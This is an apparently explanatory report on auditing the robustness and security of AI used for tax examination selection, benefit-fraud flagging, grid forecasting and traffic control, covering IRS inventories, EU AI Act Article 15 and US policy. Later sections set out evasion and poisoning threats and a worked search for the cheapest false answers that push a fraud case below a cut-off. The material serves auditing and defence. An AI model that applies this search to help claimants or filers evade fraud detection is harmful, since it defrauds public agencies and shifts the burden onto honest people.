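# Robustness and security audits of AI used for tax, fraud detection, electricity and traffic control

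## What these systems do and what an audit of them is

Tax authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose which returns to examine, and benefit agencies use it to flag possibly fraudulent claims. Electricity grid operators use it to forecast demand and look to it for help in controlling power flows. Road authorities use it to time traffic signals. Most of these systems combine a statistical model fitted to past data with ordinary software that collects the model's inputs and passes on its results. An audit of such a system is a structured judgement, by someone other than its builders, of whether evidence supports stated claims about it. This is different from an audit of a taxpayer, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) formally calls an examination.

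### One return on its way through a scoring system

Take an invented case. A self-employed caterer files a return with $90,000 of receipts and $70,000 of expenses, of which $24,000 went on vehicles. Software turns the return into a row of numbers: the amount on each line, and ratios such as vehicle costs as a share of receipts (27 percent). A model then combines the numbers into a risk score. In the simplest kind of model the score is a weighted sum,

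score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a number from the return and each w is a weight. The builders estimate the weights from older returns that an examiner has already gone through, so that they know which ones understated the tax. If high vehicle costs often went with understated tax in those cases, the weight on vehicle costs is large and the caterer's score rises.

Suppose the tax office receives 100,000 returns and has staff for 500 examinations. The cut-off is then the 500th-highest score, and a return above it this year might fall below it in a year with fewer examiners. The caterer's return scores above the cut-off, so an official opens the file, sees that she bought a delivery van, and decides whether the expense looks plausible or calls for an examination.

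The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar sequence at the IRS. In most of the compliance and fraud tools that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers, the AI produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to act on it. The IRS examines well under 1 percent of returns, according to the personal-finance outlet Money, so for nearly every taxpayer no examination follows the score.

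A model that predicts who underpays tax must learn from returns that have already been examined, and officials usually chose which ones to examine. If they rarely looked at caterers, the records contain few dishonest caterers, however many there are. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues faced this problem with Italian tax data in *Refining public policies with machine learning*. The IRS has a partial remedy in its National Research Program, which examines a statistically representative set of returns. The agency's long-standing scoring formula, the Discriminant Index Function, depends on those examinations.

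Three recent IRS AI projects learn from current returns rather than from past examination results, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. The first, for individual returns, learns how the lines of a return normally relate to each other and lists the top three issues for an examiner, who can add or drop issues together with a manager. The second gives a risk score to each corporate return and to every line of it, for companies with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Human classifiers then review the output, and the returns they rate as high risk go to field staff if staff are available. The third picks out large partnerships. A high score from such a model means, roughly, that a return is unusual. That is weaker information than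 a resemblance to returns on which examiners found unpaid tax, and an honest taxpayer with an odd year can easily look unusual.

The IRS screens for refund fraud in a similar way. An IRS official explains in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) that models flag anomalies, the flagged returns go into "buckets", and further checks against other data show whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. The IRS is also piloting an AI agent for the follow-up casework. The agent is meant to read and summarize the taxpayer's reply, build a case and hand it to an employee, who would make the decision but may have read only the agent's summary of the reply.

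### How much AI the IRS uses

The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, compared with 10 in its first public list in August 2022. GAO counted 77 of these 126 uses as still in development, which leaves 49 in operation. GAO's figures break down by purpose as follows.

| Purpose | Active | In operation | In development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal efficiency | 59 | 14 | 45 |
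| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 43 | 18 | 25 |
| Taxpayer services | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 126 | 49 | 77 |

The categories overlap. Four of the "efficiency" uses sort returns or other work by priority, and the IRS's chief data officer told GAO that such tools could equally be classed as compliance. Many of the others have little to do with choosing taxpayers. They include chatbots that answer staff questions, programs that translate 60-year-old computer code, and voice bots for callers.

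The jump from 10 to 126 also overstates the growth. The first figure comes from a public list and the second from an internal one, which includes 65 uses that the IRS considered too sensitive to publish or that were exempt as research. Some of the increase is also due to late recording, since 43 uses began before August 2022 but entered the inventory only in 2023 or later. Comparing start dates is fairer. The IRS began 84 of the 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025, so 42 already existed in mid-2022. Counting only uses that are still active, the total roughly tripled.

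Later counts are higher, though they are hard to compare with GAO's. The Treasury's next public inventory listed 61 IRS uses, up from 49 a year earlier, FedScoop reported. In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) cited a new report that put the total at "hundreds of uses". Outsiders can study only some of these uses. GAO (2026) published details of 57 of the uses in the June 2025 inventory, fewer than half, and found tools that the inventory had left out.

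### Electricity and traffic control

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so operators have to match generation to consumption second by second. They schedule power stations using forecasts, many of which now come from AI models that predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants from minutes to days ahead. Operators also need to know the present voltages and flows at every point in the grid, including points without a working meter. They usually estimate these by solving a large set of equations to find the best fit to imperfect measurements, and a trained neural network can approximate the answer faster. More recently, AI models have been used to propose switching actions. When a line is close to overload, opening a breaker or reconnecting lines inside a substation can push power onto another path, but there are far too many combinations for an operator to try by hand.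 A person in the control room generally still approves the action, perhaps with only minutes to decide.

At a road junction, wire loops under the surface, cameras or signals from vehicles show how many cars are waiting. A controller uses these readings to decide how long each direction gets a green light, and it may coordinate several junctions along a main street. Older adaptive systems follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones learn a timing policy, mostly in simulation, by trying many timings and keeping those that reduce delay. Routing software estimates travel times and sends drivers down particular roads, which changes those times. Separate hardware in the signal cabinet normally blocks conflicting green lights regardless of the software's output. A bad timing model is therefore more likely to cause long queues and delay ambulances than to cause a crash in the junction.

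### Errors, changes and attacks

A *false positive* is a case the system flags but should not have, such as the caterer if her expenses turn out to be genuine. A *false negative* is a case it should have flagged but missed, such as a restaurant that hides half its cash takings and gets a low score. The IRS measures false positives indirectly through the no-change rate, the percentage of examinations that end with no change to the return. This measure is rough because an examiner may fail to find an error.

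*Robustness* is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, a demand forecast is robust to missing data if it stays usable when a tenth of the weather stations stop reporting. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that robustness is always relative to a particular kind of change, and that evidence about one kind does not carry over to every other kind. A forecast that copes with missing weather data may still fail in a heatwave hotter than any in its training data. Such a heatwave would be an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it now receives. New tax laws can also cause distribution shift by leading to new compliance behavior, and IRS officials told GAO that they may need to retrain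 models when this happens.

*Security* means protecting the system, its data and its outputs from people who try to misuse or corrupt them, for example by preventing anyone outside the control room from altering grid measurements on their way to the operator's screen. Robustness and security overlap when someone deliberately changes an input. In *evasion*, the attacker changes the inputs to a finished model. For example, the caterer spreads false vehicle costs over several lines until her score drops below the cut-off. In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the data or components used to build the model, so that the model itself is wrong. For example, a corrupt clerk who marks fraudulent returns as "no change" in the examination records would train the next model to treat such returns as harmless.

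The severity of either threat depends on the *threat model*, the assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. A taxpayer who can edit only her own return and never sees her score is a much weaker attacker than a former employee with a copy of the model.

Auditors' access to a system also varies. An auditor with *black-box access* can only query the system, for example by submitting made-up returns and reading the scores. *White-box access* also lets the auditor inspect the internal parameters, such as the weight on vehicle costs in the caterer's case. Owotogbe and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, documents, data and internal test results that surround a model. An auditor may need this more than the weights, because the fault can be in the software that supplies the model's inputs.

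### Accuracy, tests and audits

The invented tax office shows how uninformative an accuracy figure can be. Suppose 5,000 of its 100,000 returns understate the tax, and its 500 examinations find 300 of these. The other 200 examinations, 40 percent of the total, are false positives involving people who did nothing wrong, and 4,700 understated returns go unflagged. The system has classified 300 + 94,800 = 95,100 returns correctly, an accuracy of 95.1 percent. A system that flagged nobody would reach 95.0 percent. The IRS official who spoke to Bracken called the agency "99% accurate" at thwarting attempted identity-theft refund fraud. That may well be right, but the figure doesn't measure how many honest people waited for their refunds or how well the filters would handle a new kind of fraud.

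A test goes further than an accuracy figure because the tester deliberately changes something and observes the effect. An audit starts from a *robustness claim*, a statement that a named system will meet a stated standard under stated conditions. A grid operator might claim that its one-hour demand forecast stays within 3 percent of actual demand in at least 95 percent of hours, even when a twentieth of the measurements are missing. The 95 percent is the *acceptance criterion*, the result needed to pass, and the operator should set it before the test. If engineers delete a twentieth of the measurements from 1,000 past hours, rerun the forecast, and find that it stays within the 3 percent limit in 962 of those hours, it passes.

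The auditor then checks whether the 1,000 hours included winter evenings or all came from a mild spring. The auditor also checks whether the engineers deleted readings at random, since in practice a failed substation cuts off a whole neighborhood's readings at once, and whether the version they tested is the one now running in the control room. Depending on the answers, the auditor might accept the claim, accept it for mild weather only, or conclude that the evidence cannot settle it. The last outcome is realistic, because *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that inspectors found no testing documents for four of five IRS AI uses.

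An audit's conclusion can depend on the criterion it uses. TIGTA reports that, in a pilot, an IRS model for selecting individual returns would have brought in more tax per hour of examination but would also have raised the no-change rate (the share of examinations that end with no change to the tax owed). The model therefore does better on revenue but worse on the burden it puts on compliant taxpayers. IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy it.

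There is no settled procedure for robustness audits. Owotogbe and colleagues used 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners to draw up 44 requirements that any such procedure should meet. Four-fifths of the practitioners' ratings were favorable. The practitioners also added one requirement not found in the publications, on components and services that outside suppliers control. The evaluation covered only practitioners' opinions of the list, so it is not yet known whether the list works in a real audit.

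### People who respond and networks that react

A tax or fraud model scores people, who can respond to it. Taxpayers and their advisers notice which entries lead to a letter from the tax office, and some will change what they report. This process is slow. According to TIGTA, examinations of large businesses that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average. The model's builders therefore wait a long time to learn whether a score was right, and they never learn this for most low-scoring returns because nobody examines those returns. The slow pace does give officials time to review the file and taxpayers time to object.

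A grid or traffic controller acts on a physical network within seconds or minutes, too fast for people to review each decision carefully. Its mistakes tend to show up quickly in the measurements, but they can also spread quickly. For example, when one overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to the neighboring lines and may overload those. Safe operation therefore depends heavily on the *fallback*, the simpler procedure, automatic or human, that takes over when operators switch off or distrust the AI. At a junction, this may be a fixed signal plan that ignores the sensors. An auditor of a traffic system would want to see it switch to that plan in heavy traffic, whereas an auditor of a tax model would spend more time on what taxpayers could learn about the score.

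The two groups overlap somewhat. Drivers respond to routing advice, and some will try to manipulate it. A refund-fraud filter has to catch fraud before the Treasury pays the refund.

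## Turning legal requirements into claims that can be tested

Auditors need a standard to test a robustness claim against, and they usually look first to the law. The two most relevant sets of rules are the European Union's AI Act, which covers public and private bodies, and White House memorandum M-25-21, which governs US federal agencies. Both require the people responsible for certain systems to test them, but neither gives a figure to compare the results with.

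### What Article 15 requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the organization that develops a system or commissions it and puts it into service under its own name. A benefits agency that builds its own fraud model is therefore a provider as well as a user.

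*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article does not require them to declare a level of robustness, so an auditor can expect to find an accuracy figure in the instructions but may have to look for any robustness figure in the provider's test reports.

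The standard for faults is that a system should be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers may meet this standard through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, such as a fixed signal plan that takes over at a junction when the sensors fail.

Article 15 also covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a tax model sends examiners mainly to caterers, next year's examination records will contain more dishonest caterers, and a model that learns from those records may send even more examiners to caterers. The duty to reduce such loops applies to systems that "continue to learn" after they enter service. It is doubtful whether this includes a model that an agency freezes and then rebuilds each year from new records, though the same loop occurs there more slowly. *Robustness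 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift. On that view, the general duty of resilience could cover the annual rebuild even if the specific duty does not.

The security paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the following:

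- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of ready-made components that the builders use in training
- evasion, which the Act also calls *adversarial examples*
- *confidentiality attacks*, for example extracting personal records from a model that learned from them
- flaws in the model itself.

This wording does not clearly cover evasion by the people a model scores. A claimant who slants the answers on her own benefit form is hardly an unauthorised third party, since she is entitled to submit the form and does not break into any system. Yet her answers may well be inputs designed to make the model err. Until a court settles the point, an auditor would be wise to test for this kind of evasion.

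### Traffic, electricity and benefits

Annex III of the Act exhaustively lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, and two entries are relevant here. Point 2 covers safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of electricity, among other infrastructure. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples.

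| AI system | Draft classification | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | High-risk | Direct effect on road safety |
| Analyzes traffic flow without changing signals | Not high-risk | Traffic systems can function without it |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid load, stability or shutdown | High-risk | Supports critical functions |
| Forecasts electricity demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
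| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk | No direct link to harm |
| Flags benefit applications for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |

The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects supervisors to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The guidelines narrow the infrastructure entry considerably. An operator's system counts only if the member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive, which may leave out a small town's road department. AI that serves only cybersecurity, such as a monitor that looks for intruders on a grid's communication network, also falls outside point 2.

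Some of the Commission's classifications are hard to defend on safety grounds alone. It classes imbalance forecasts as not high-risk, even though it concedes that a faulty one could mislead the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. Neither list for electricity includes tools that propose switching actions. An operator can't take such a tool out of the high-risk class just by having a person approve each action, because the Commission looks at the system's intended purpose.

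The draft also predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a signal-timing model may be intended only to shorten queues, but its failure might hold up ambulances. Its classification then depends on what happens when it fails, which a robustness test can help to determine. Under the draft guidelines, readers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so the hardware that blocks conflicting green lights would be relevant evidence.

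It is harder to argue that benefit-fraud models are not high-risk. According to the Commission, a system that flags claims is high-risk even if a caseworker then decides whether each claim is fraudulent. Article 6(3) exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya excludes any Annex III system that profiles people from this exemption. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's finances, reliability or behavior, and most fraud scores do this.

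### Why many tax models fall outside

Annex III has no entry for taxation, so a tax model is high-risk only if it fits another entry. The most likely one is law enforcement, but one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, largely excludes tax models from it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, systems specifically intended for "administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. This exemption covers choosing returns for an ordinary examination, which is an administrative task, but not a tool that criminal investigators use to profile suspected tax evaders.

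The entry on benefits doesn't cover much tax work either. The Commission's draft excludes tax remission from it because remission is not a benefit or service as such, even when it supports people financially. So if the caterer from the earlier example lived in the EU, Article 15 would probably not apply to the model that ranked her income-tax return, but it would apply to a model that ranked her claim for housing benefit. A tax authority that also pays family benefits could run one model of each kind.

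Mishcon de Reya's copy of Annex III shows that the exception for AI that detects financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring, so a benefits agency can't rely on it.

### The new dates and the missing standards

The Annex III duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 regulation moved them to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

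The Act will generally apply to systems already in service by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. A benefit-fraud model that enters service in November 2027 may therefore run for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applies to it. An older anomaly detector at a privately owned grid company has no final deadline. The exemption covers the type and model of a system, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged older design after 2027. To determine which rules apply, an auditor needs the date when the first unit entered service and a record of every redesign since.

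Providers can show compliance most easily by following *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the matching requirement. The European Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise. Two of the drafts concern Article 15 directly: prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. ("prEN" marks a European standard that is still a draft.)

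According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on October 21, 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines for these drafts in April and August 2025. They published a first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The AI Act offers a second route for cybersecurity, treating the requirements of Article 15 as met if a system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity under that law covers them. An auditor who receives such a declaration should check whether it covers poisoning and evasion or only ordinary software security.

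The main argument for the delay is that the standards are late. According to the 2026 regulation's recitals, keeping the original date without standards, guidance and national supervisors in place would have raised the cost of compliance unjustifiably. Members of the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), gives the aim as preventing legal uncertainty. The argument is reasonable, since a provider that has to reach an "appropriate" level with no standard to consult can only guess what that level is.

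Critics reply that the extra time does not improve the Act's substance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has merely bought itself time. In her view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues instead found shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and gaps between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research. The 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Article 15, so the delay will help with these problems only if the standards writers use it to clarify what the article leaves vague.

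Under the EU AI Act, providers of benefit, traffic and grid systems assess their own conformity, so the Act will not produce independent audits of these systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessment body.

### High-impact AI in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum doesn't bind private utilities or cities that time their own traffic signals. The IRS (2026) applies it through *IRS Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, a chapter of the agency's internal manual.

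AI is *high-impact* under the memorandum if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, safety or critical infrastructure. The IRS lists uses that officials must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control systems, safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, the detection of fraud against government services, and AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer will face an audit. The caterer's model is therefore presumed to be high-impact in the United States, although Article 15 probably does not apply to it in Europe.

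An official can rebut the presumption by arguing that the AI's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. For example, a manager might argue that the examiner who opens the file makes the real decision and the score only indicates where to look. The IRS requires officials to record and justify such a conclusion. A cross-functional AI Assurance Team then reviews it, and a senior board makes the final decision.

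For each high-impact use, the project team must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an AI impact assessment
3. monitor performance and possible harm during use
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and accountability
6. offer remedies or appeals
7. consult users and the public and take account of their feedback.

The impact assessment must cover, among other things, the quality of the data, the potential impacts and the results of an independent review. The AI Assurance Team does this review, so it is independent of the project but not of the IRS. Only the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a practice. The responsible official must argue in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the chief AI officer must certify each year that the waiver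 is still necessary. Pilot projects can skip practices with certification from the IRS itself.

The policy also requires officials to plan to stop using a high-impact system that is "not performing at an appropriate level" until they have fixed the problem. If they cannot properly reduce the risk, the IRS must stop using the system. Inspectors could not find some test documents, which suggests that staff do not always follow these rules.

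The American rules are stronger than Article 15 on procedure and appeals but weaker on security. One of the policy's general principles calls for resilience to adversarial manipulation, but the seven practices don't name a specific attack. A team could therefore test only accuracy on last year's tax returns and plausibly report that it had done pre-deployment testing.

### From "appropriate" to a number

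"Appropriate level" appears in both systems, and neither gives it a value. This is sensible, because Article 15 has to cover exam-marking software as well as traffic lights, and no single error rate would suit both. But it also means that a provider can comply on paper without showing very much. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance aid from a German research institute, breaks the article down into yes-or-no checks. One check is that the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, so a provider whose system did badly in those tests could still answer yes.

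To turn the legal duty into a claim that can fail a test, the agency and the auditor need to specify five parts.

The first is the *system*, meaning the exact version of the model, the software that prepares its inputs, and the cut-off at which it acts. Changing any of these can change the result.

The *conditions* are the circumstances the claim covers, such as the type of application, the season, or the number of missing sensors. Anything left out is untested, and it is better to write that down than to let readers assume it was tested.

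The *threat model* needs more detail than the phrase "resilient to attack" provides. It should specify the attacker's aims and knowledge, how far she can change each input, how many attempts she gets, and what she loses by trying. The last item is easy to forget, but a claimant who avoids a flag by declaring so much income that she loses the benefit has gained nothing. If the claim being tested covers only accidents, the threat model should state that there is no attacker.

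The *measure* turns the behavior into a number, and it differs between accidents and attacks. For accidents, a tester usually wants the average result over conditions that are likely to occur. An attacker picks the condition that suits her best, so the tester has to look for the worst case. Let s(x) be the score of a case x, let c be the cut-off at or above which the system flags it, and let A(x) be all the versions of x that the threat model allows, including x itself. A flagged case escapes if

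min s(x′) < c, taken over every x′ in A(x),

meaning that at least one allowed version scores below the cut-off. The escape rate is the number of fraudulent cases that escape divided by the number that the system flagged before any changes.

The fifth part is the *acceptance criterion*. It should come from the consequences of failure, such as money lost or reserve power available, and the people who answer for those consequences should set it.

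The following claims show all five parts. Every number in them is illustrative.

| Part | Benefit-fraud model | Grid demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 and its input software, flagging scores of 0.70 or more | Version 7 of the one-hour forecast, as installed in the control room |
| Conditions | Housing-benefit renewals under the current rules | November to February, 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., with readings missing from one of 20 regions |
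| Threat model | A claimant with a well-informed adviser alters up to three self-reported answers | No attacker; readings fail by accident |
| Measure | Escape rate; share of honest claimants flagged | Share of hours in which demand exceeds the forecast by more than 400 megawatts (MW) |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 10 percent escape; at most 4 percent of honest claimants flagged | At most 1 percent of hours |

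### Testing the benefit-fraud claim

Suppose the agency receives 40,000 renewals a year. The attacker is a claimant who hides a partner's income and wants to keep her payments. She can change her stated rent by up to 10 percent, her stated working hours by up to five a week, and her moving-in date by up to a month. Larger changes would contradict documents the agency already holds. She cannot change the payroll data, which come from employers. She files once and never sees her score, but her adviser has watched many clients' claims go through, so the agency cautiously assumes that the adviser will find the best permitted change.

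The tester takes 400 past claims in which caseworkers confirmed fraud. The model flags 300 of them. For each of the 300, the tester searches for the lowest score among the permitted combinations of rent, hours and date that still leave the claimant entitled to the benefit. In 42 cases the score falls below 0.70. The escape rate is 42/300 = 14 percent, and the model fails the test.

The tester also runs the model on 5,000 randomly checked claims in which caseworkers found nothing wrong. The model flags 190 of these, or 3.8 percent, which is just within the limit.

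The agency's easiest response is to lower the cut-off to 0.65. The model then flags 310 of the 400 frauds, and 28 of those escape, a rate of 9 percent, so it passes the first criterion. But it also flags 260 of the 5,000 honest claims, or 5.2 percent, and fails the second. If about 39,000 of the 40,000 renewals are honest, the lower cut-off would send investigators to roughly 550 more innocent households each year. Judged by the first criterion alone, the change would have looked like an improvement in robustness.

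It might be better to reduce the number of answers the claimant can change. If the agency took the rent from a landlord register, she could change only two, and the tester would repeat the search with those. The agency would then need to ask who can alter the register. Neither version of the claim covers a clerk who falsifies the training records. That would need a separate claim with a different threat model.

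### Testing the grid-forecast claim

Under the draft guidelines, a demand forecast is not high-risk, so Article 15 would not require a European operator to make this claim. The operator still has a reason to make it, because it holds reserve power to cover forecast errors and needs to know whether the reserve is enough.

The earlier example of a forecast claim allowed errors above 3 percent in one hour out of twenty. That is 438 hours a year, with no limit on the size of the error, and all of them could be winter evenings, when demand is highest. The size of a 3 percent error also varies with demand, from 120 MW when demand is 4,000 MW to 300 MW when it is 10,000 MW. The new claim therefore uses megawatts, and it counts only shortfalls, the hours when demand exceeds the forecast. The limit of 400 MW is the operator's reserve.

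Three winters of 120 evenings, with four hours per evening, give 1,440 hours to test. The tester reruns the forecast 20 times for each hour, deleting the readings from a different region each time, for a total of 28,800 runs. The shortfall exceeds 400 MW in 230 runs (0.8 percent), so the forecast passes.

When the region around the capital loses its readings, 65 of the 1,440 runs exceed the limit, a rate of 4.5 percent. The other 19 regions average 0.6 percent and pull the overall figure down. If each region is equally likely to lose its readings, the overall average is a fair summary of the risk from accidents. If the capital's communication links are older and fail more often, the average understates this risk, and the tester should weight the regions by how often each loses its readings. An attacker who could cut off one region's readings would choose the capital, so a claim about attacks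 would have to use the 4.5 percent and would fail.

The operator could change the criterion to require every region to stay below 1 percent, and then add a second data link for the capital or hold more reserve whenever the capital's readings are missing. It also needs a rule for evenings when readings from two regions are missing at once, since the claim covers the loss of only one. The rule might be to switch to a simpler forecast based on the previous week's demand, and that forecast needs its own tested claim.

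## Manipulation of tax and fraud models by the people they score

The benefit-fraud test in the previous section allowed every claimant the same changes, such as a rent up to 10 percent higher or lower. Real filers and claimants also weigh what they could gain from a false answer against what they could lose. A test that ignores this can count ways of avoiding detection that nobody would bother to try, and it can miss large lies that would be well worth telling.

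### When a false answer pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the situation as a game with two moves. The agency first publishes its decision rule f. A person with true features x then reports the features x′ that maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is +1 for a favorable decision and −1 for an unfavorable one, and c is the cost of reporting x′ when the truth is x. Moving from an unfavorable to a favorable decision is worth 2, so a person misreports only if the cheapest acceptable false report costs less than 2. In money terms, she misreports if the cost is less than what the decision is worth to her.

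Suppose a benefits agency scores claims from 0 to 100 and investigates every claim at or above a cut-off. Claimants can lower their scores by giving false answers, but each point costs them $100, for example in advisers' fees. Ruth is entitled to the benefit, but her truthful answers score 62, and an investigation would cost her $400 by delaying her payment. Owen and Carla are not entitled to it. Their truthful answers score 66 and 78, and an investigation would cost each of them $1,500 in benefits.

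| Cut-off | Ruth (entitled, 62) | Owen (not entitled, 66) | Carla (not entitled, 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Truthful, flagged | Truthful, flagged | Truthful, flagged |
| 60 | Pays $300 to score 59 | Pays $700 to score 59 | Truthful, flagged |
| 70 | Truthful, not flagged | Truthful, not flagged | Pays $900 to score 69 |

At a cut-off of 60, Carla would need to spend $1,900 to avoid a $1,500 loss, so she doesn't try. If the agency raises the cut-off to 70, perhaps because it is short of investigators, Ruth and Owen stop lying and Carla starts. If it lowers the cut-off to 50, nobody lies, because reaching a safe score would cost more than it saves, but Ruth then has to wait for money she is entitled to.

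An agency that expects people to lie will tend to choose a stricter rule than it would if everyone were truthful, and some of the burden falls on honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which fully qualified people have to make an extra effort only because others might cheat.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for choosing the rule when costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost is an amount set by the reported position minus an amount set by the true one, or zero if the difference is negative. The costs in the example have this form. For costs in general, they proved that even a good approximation is NP-hard to find, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this result within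 a broader theory of predictions that change the behavior they predict. If a supplier calls its model "strategy-proof", an auditor should therefore ask what costs the supplier assumed.

### Records that have to add up

Most research on evasion began with images. An attacker can shift every pixel slightly, and testers usually limit the total shift so that a person wouldn't notice it. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this limit doesn't suit tabular data, because each column has its own meaning and even a small change can produce an impossible record.

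Some attacks produce records that cannot exist. For example, a $12,000 loan over 36 months at 1 percent a month has a monthly installment of $398.57, so an attack that lowers only the installment produces an impossible loan. A similar problem occurs with categories, which software usually stores as a row of zeros with a single 1. An attack of the kind used on images can turn that row into a mix of categories. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. A filing system can reject such a record before the model scores it.

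Whether a change is noticeable may not matter much. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) question whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone can be "imperceptible". They argue that testers should limit how much the attacker can spend, rather than how noticeable the change is. They add that attacks differ in value, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 brings in more than one of $200.

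Some fields are also out of the attacker's reach altogether, like the payroll data in the benefit-fraud test.

### The search an auditor runs

These differences turn the search from the previous section into a search for the cheapest lie that works. For a fraudulent case x that the model flags, the auditor looks for the altered record x′ that

minimizes c(x, x′), subject to s(x′) < cut-off,

where x′ must also obey every arithmetic and category rule and must leave unchanged every field that the filer cannot control. The case is a profitable escape if the gain from avoiding the flag exceeds this minimum cost.

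There are usually too many combinations of changes to try them all. Kireev and colleagues instead use a greedy search. It tries every permitted change to a single field, keeps the one that moves the score furthest per dollar, and repeats until the record passes or the budget is spent. Across their models, the median attack cost the same as the cheapest possible one. A few cost over 100 times as much, so the search can make a vulnerable case look safe. An auditor can rerun the apparently safe cases with a slower, more thorough search.

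The auditor can then report how much the agency loses for each dollar claimants spend on evading the model. In the previous section's invented test, 42 of 300 flagged frauds escaped. Suppose each escape costs the agency $4,000 and the claimant $500, so the agency loses $8 per dollar spent. If the agency takes rents from a landlord register, perhaps only 15 frauds escape, and each costs the claimant $1,600. The agency's loss then falls to $2.50 per dollar spent, and its total loss falls from $168,000 to $60,000. The auditor should report both the ratio and the total, because a high ratio may not matter when the total loss is small.

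### Results on public loan and fraud data

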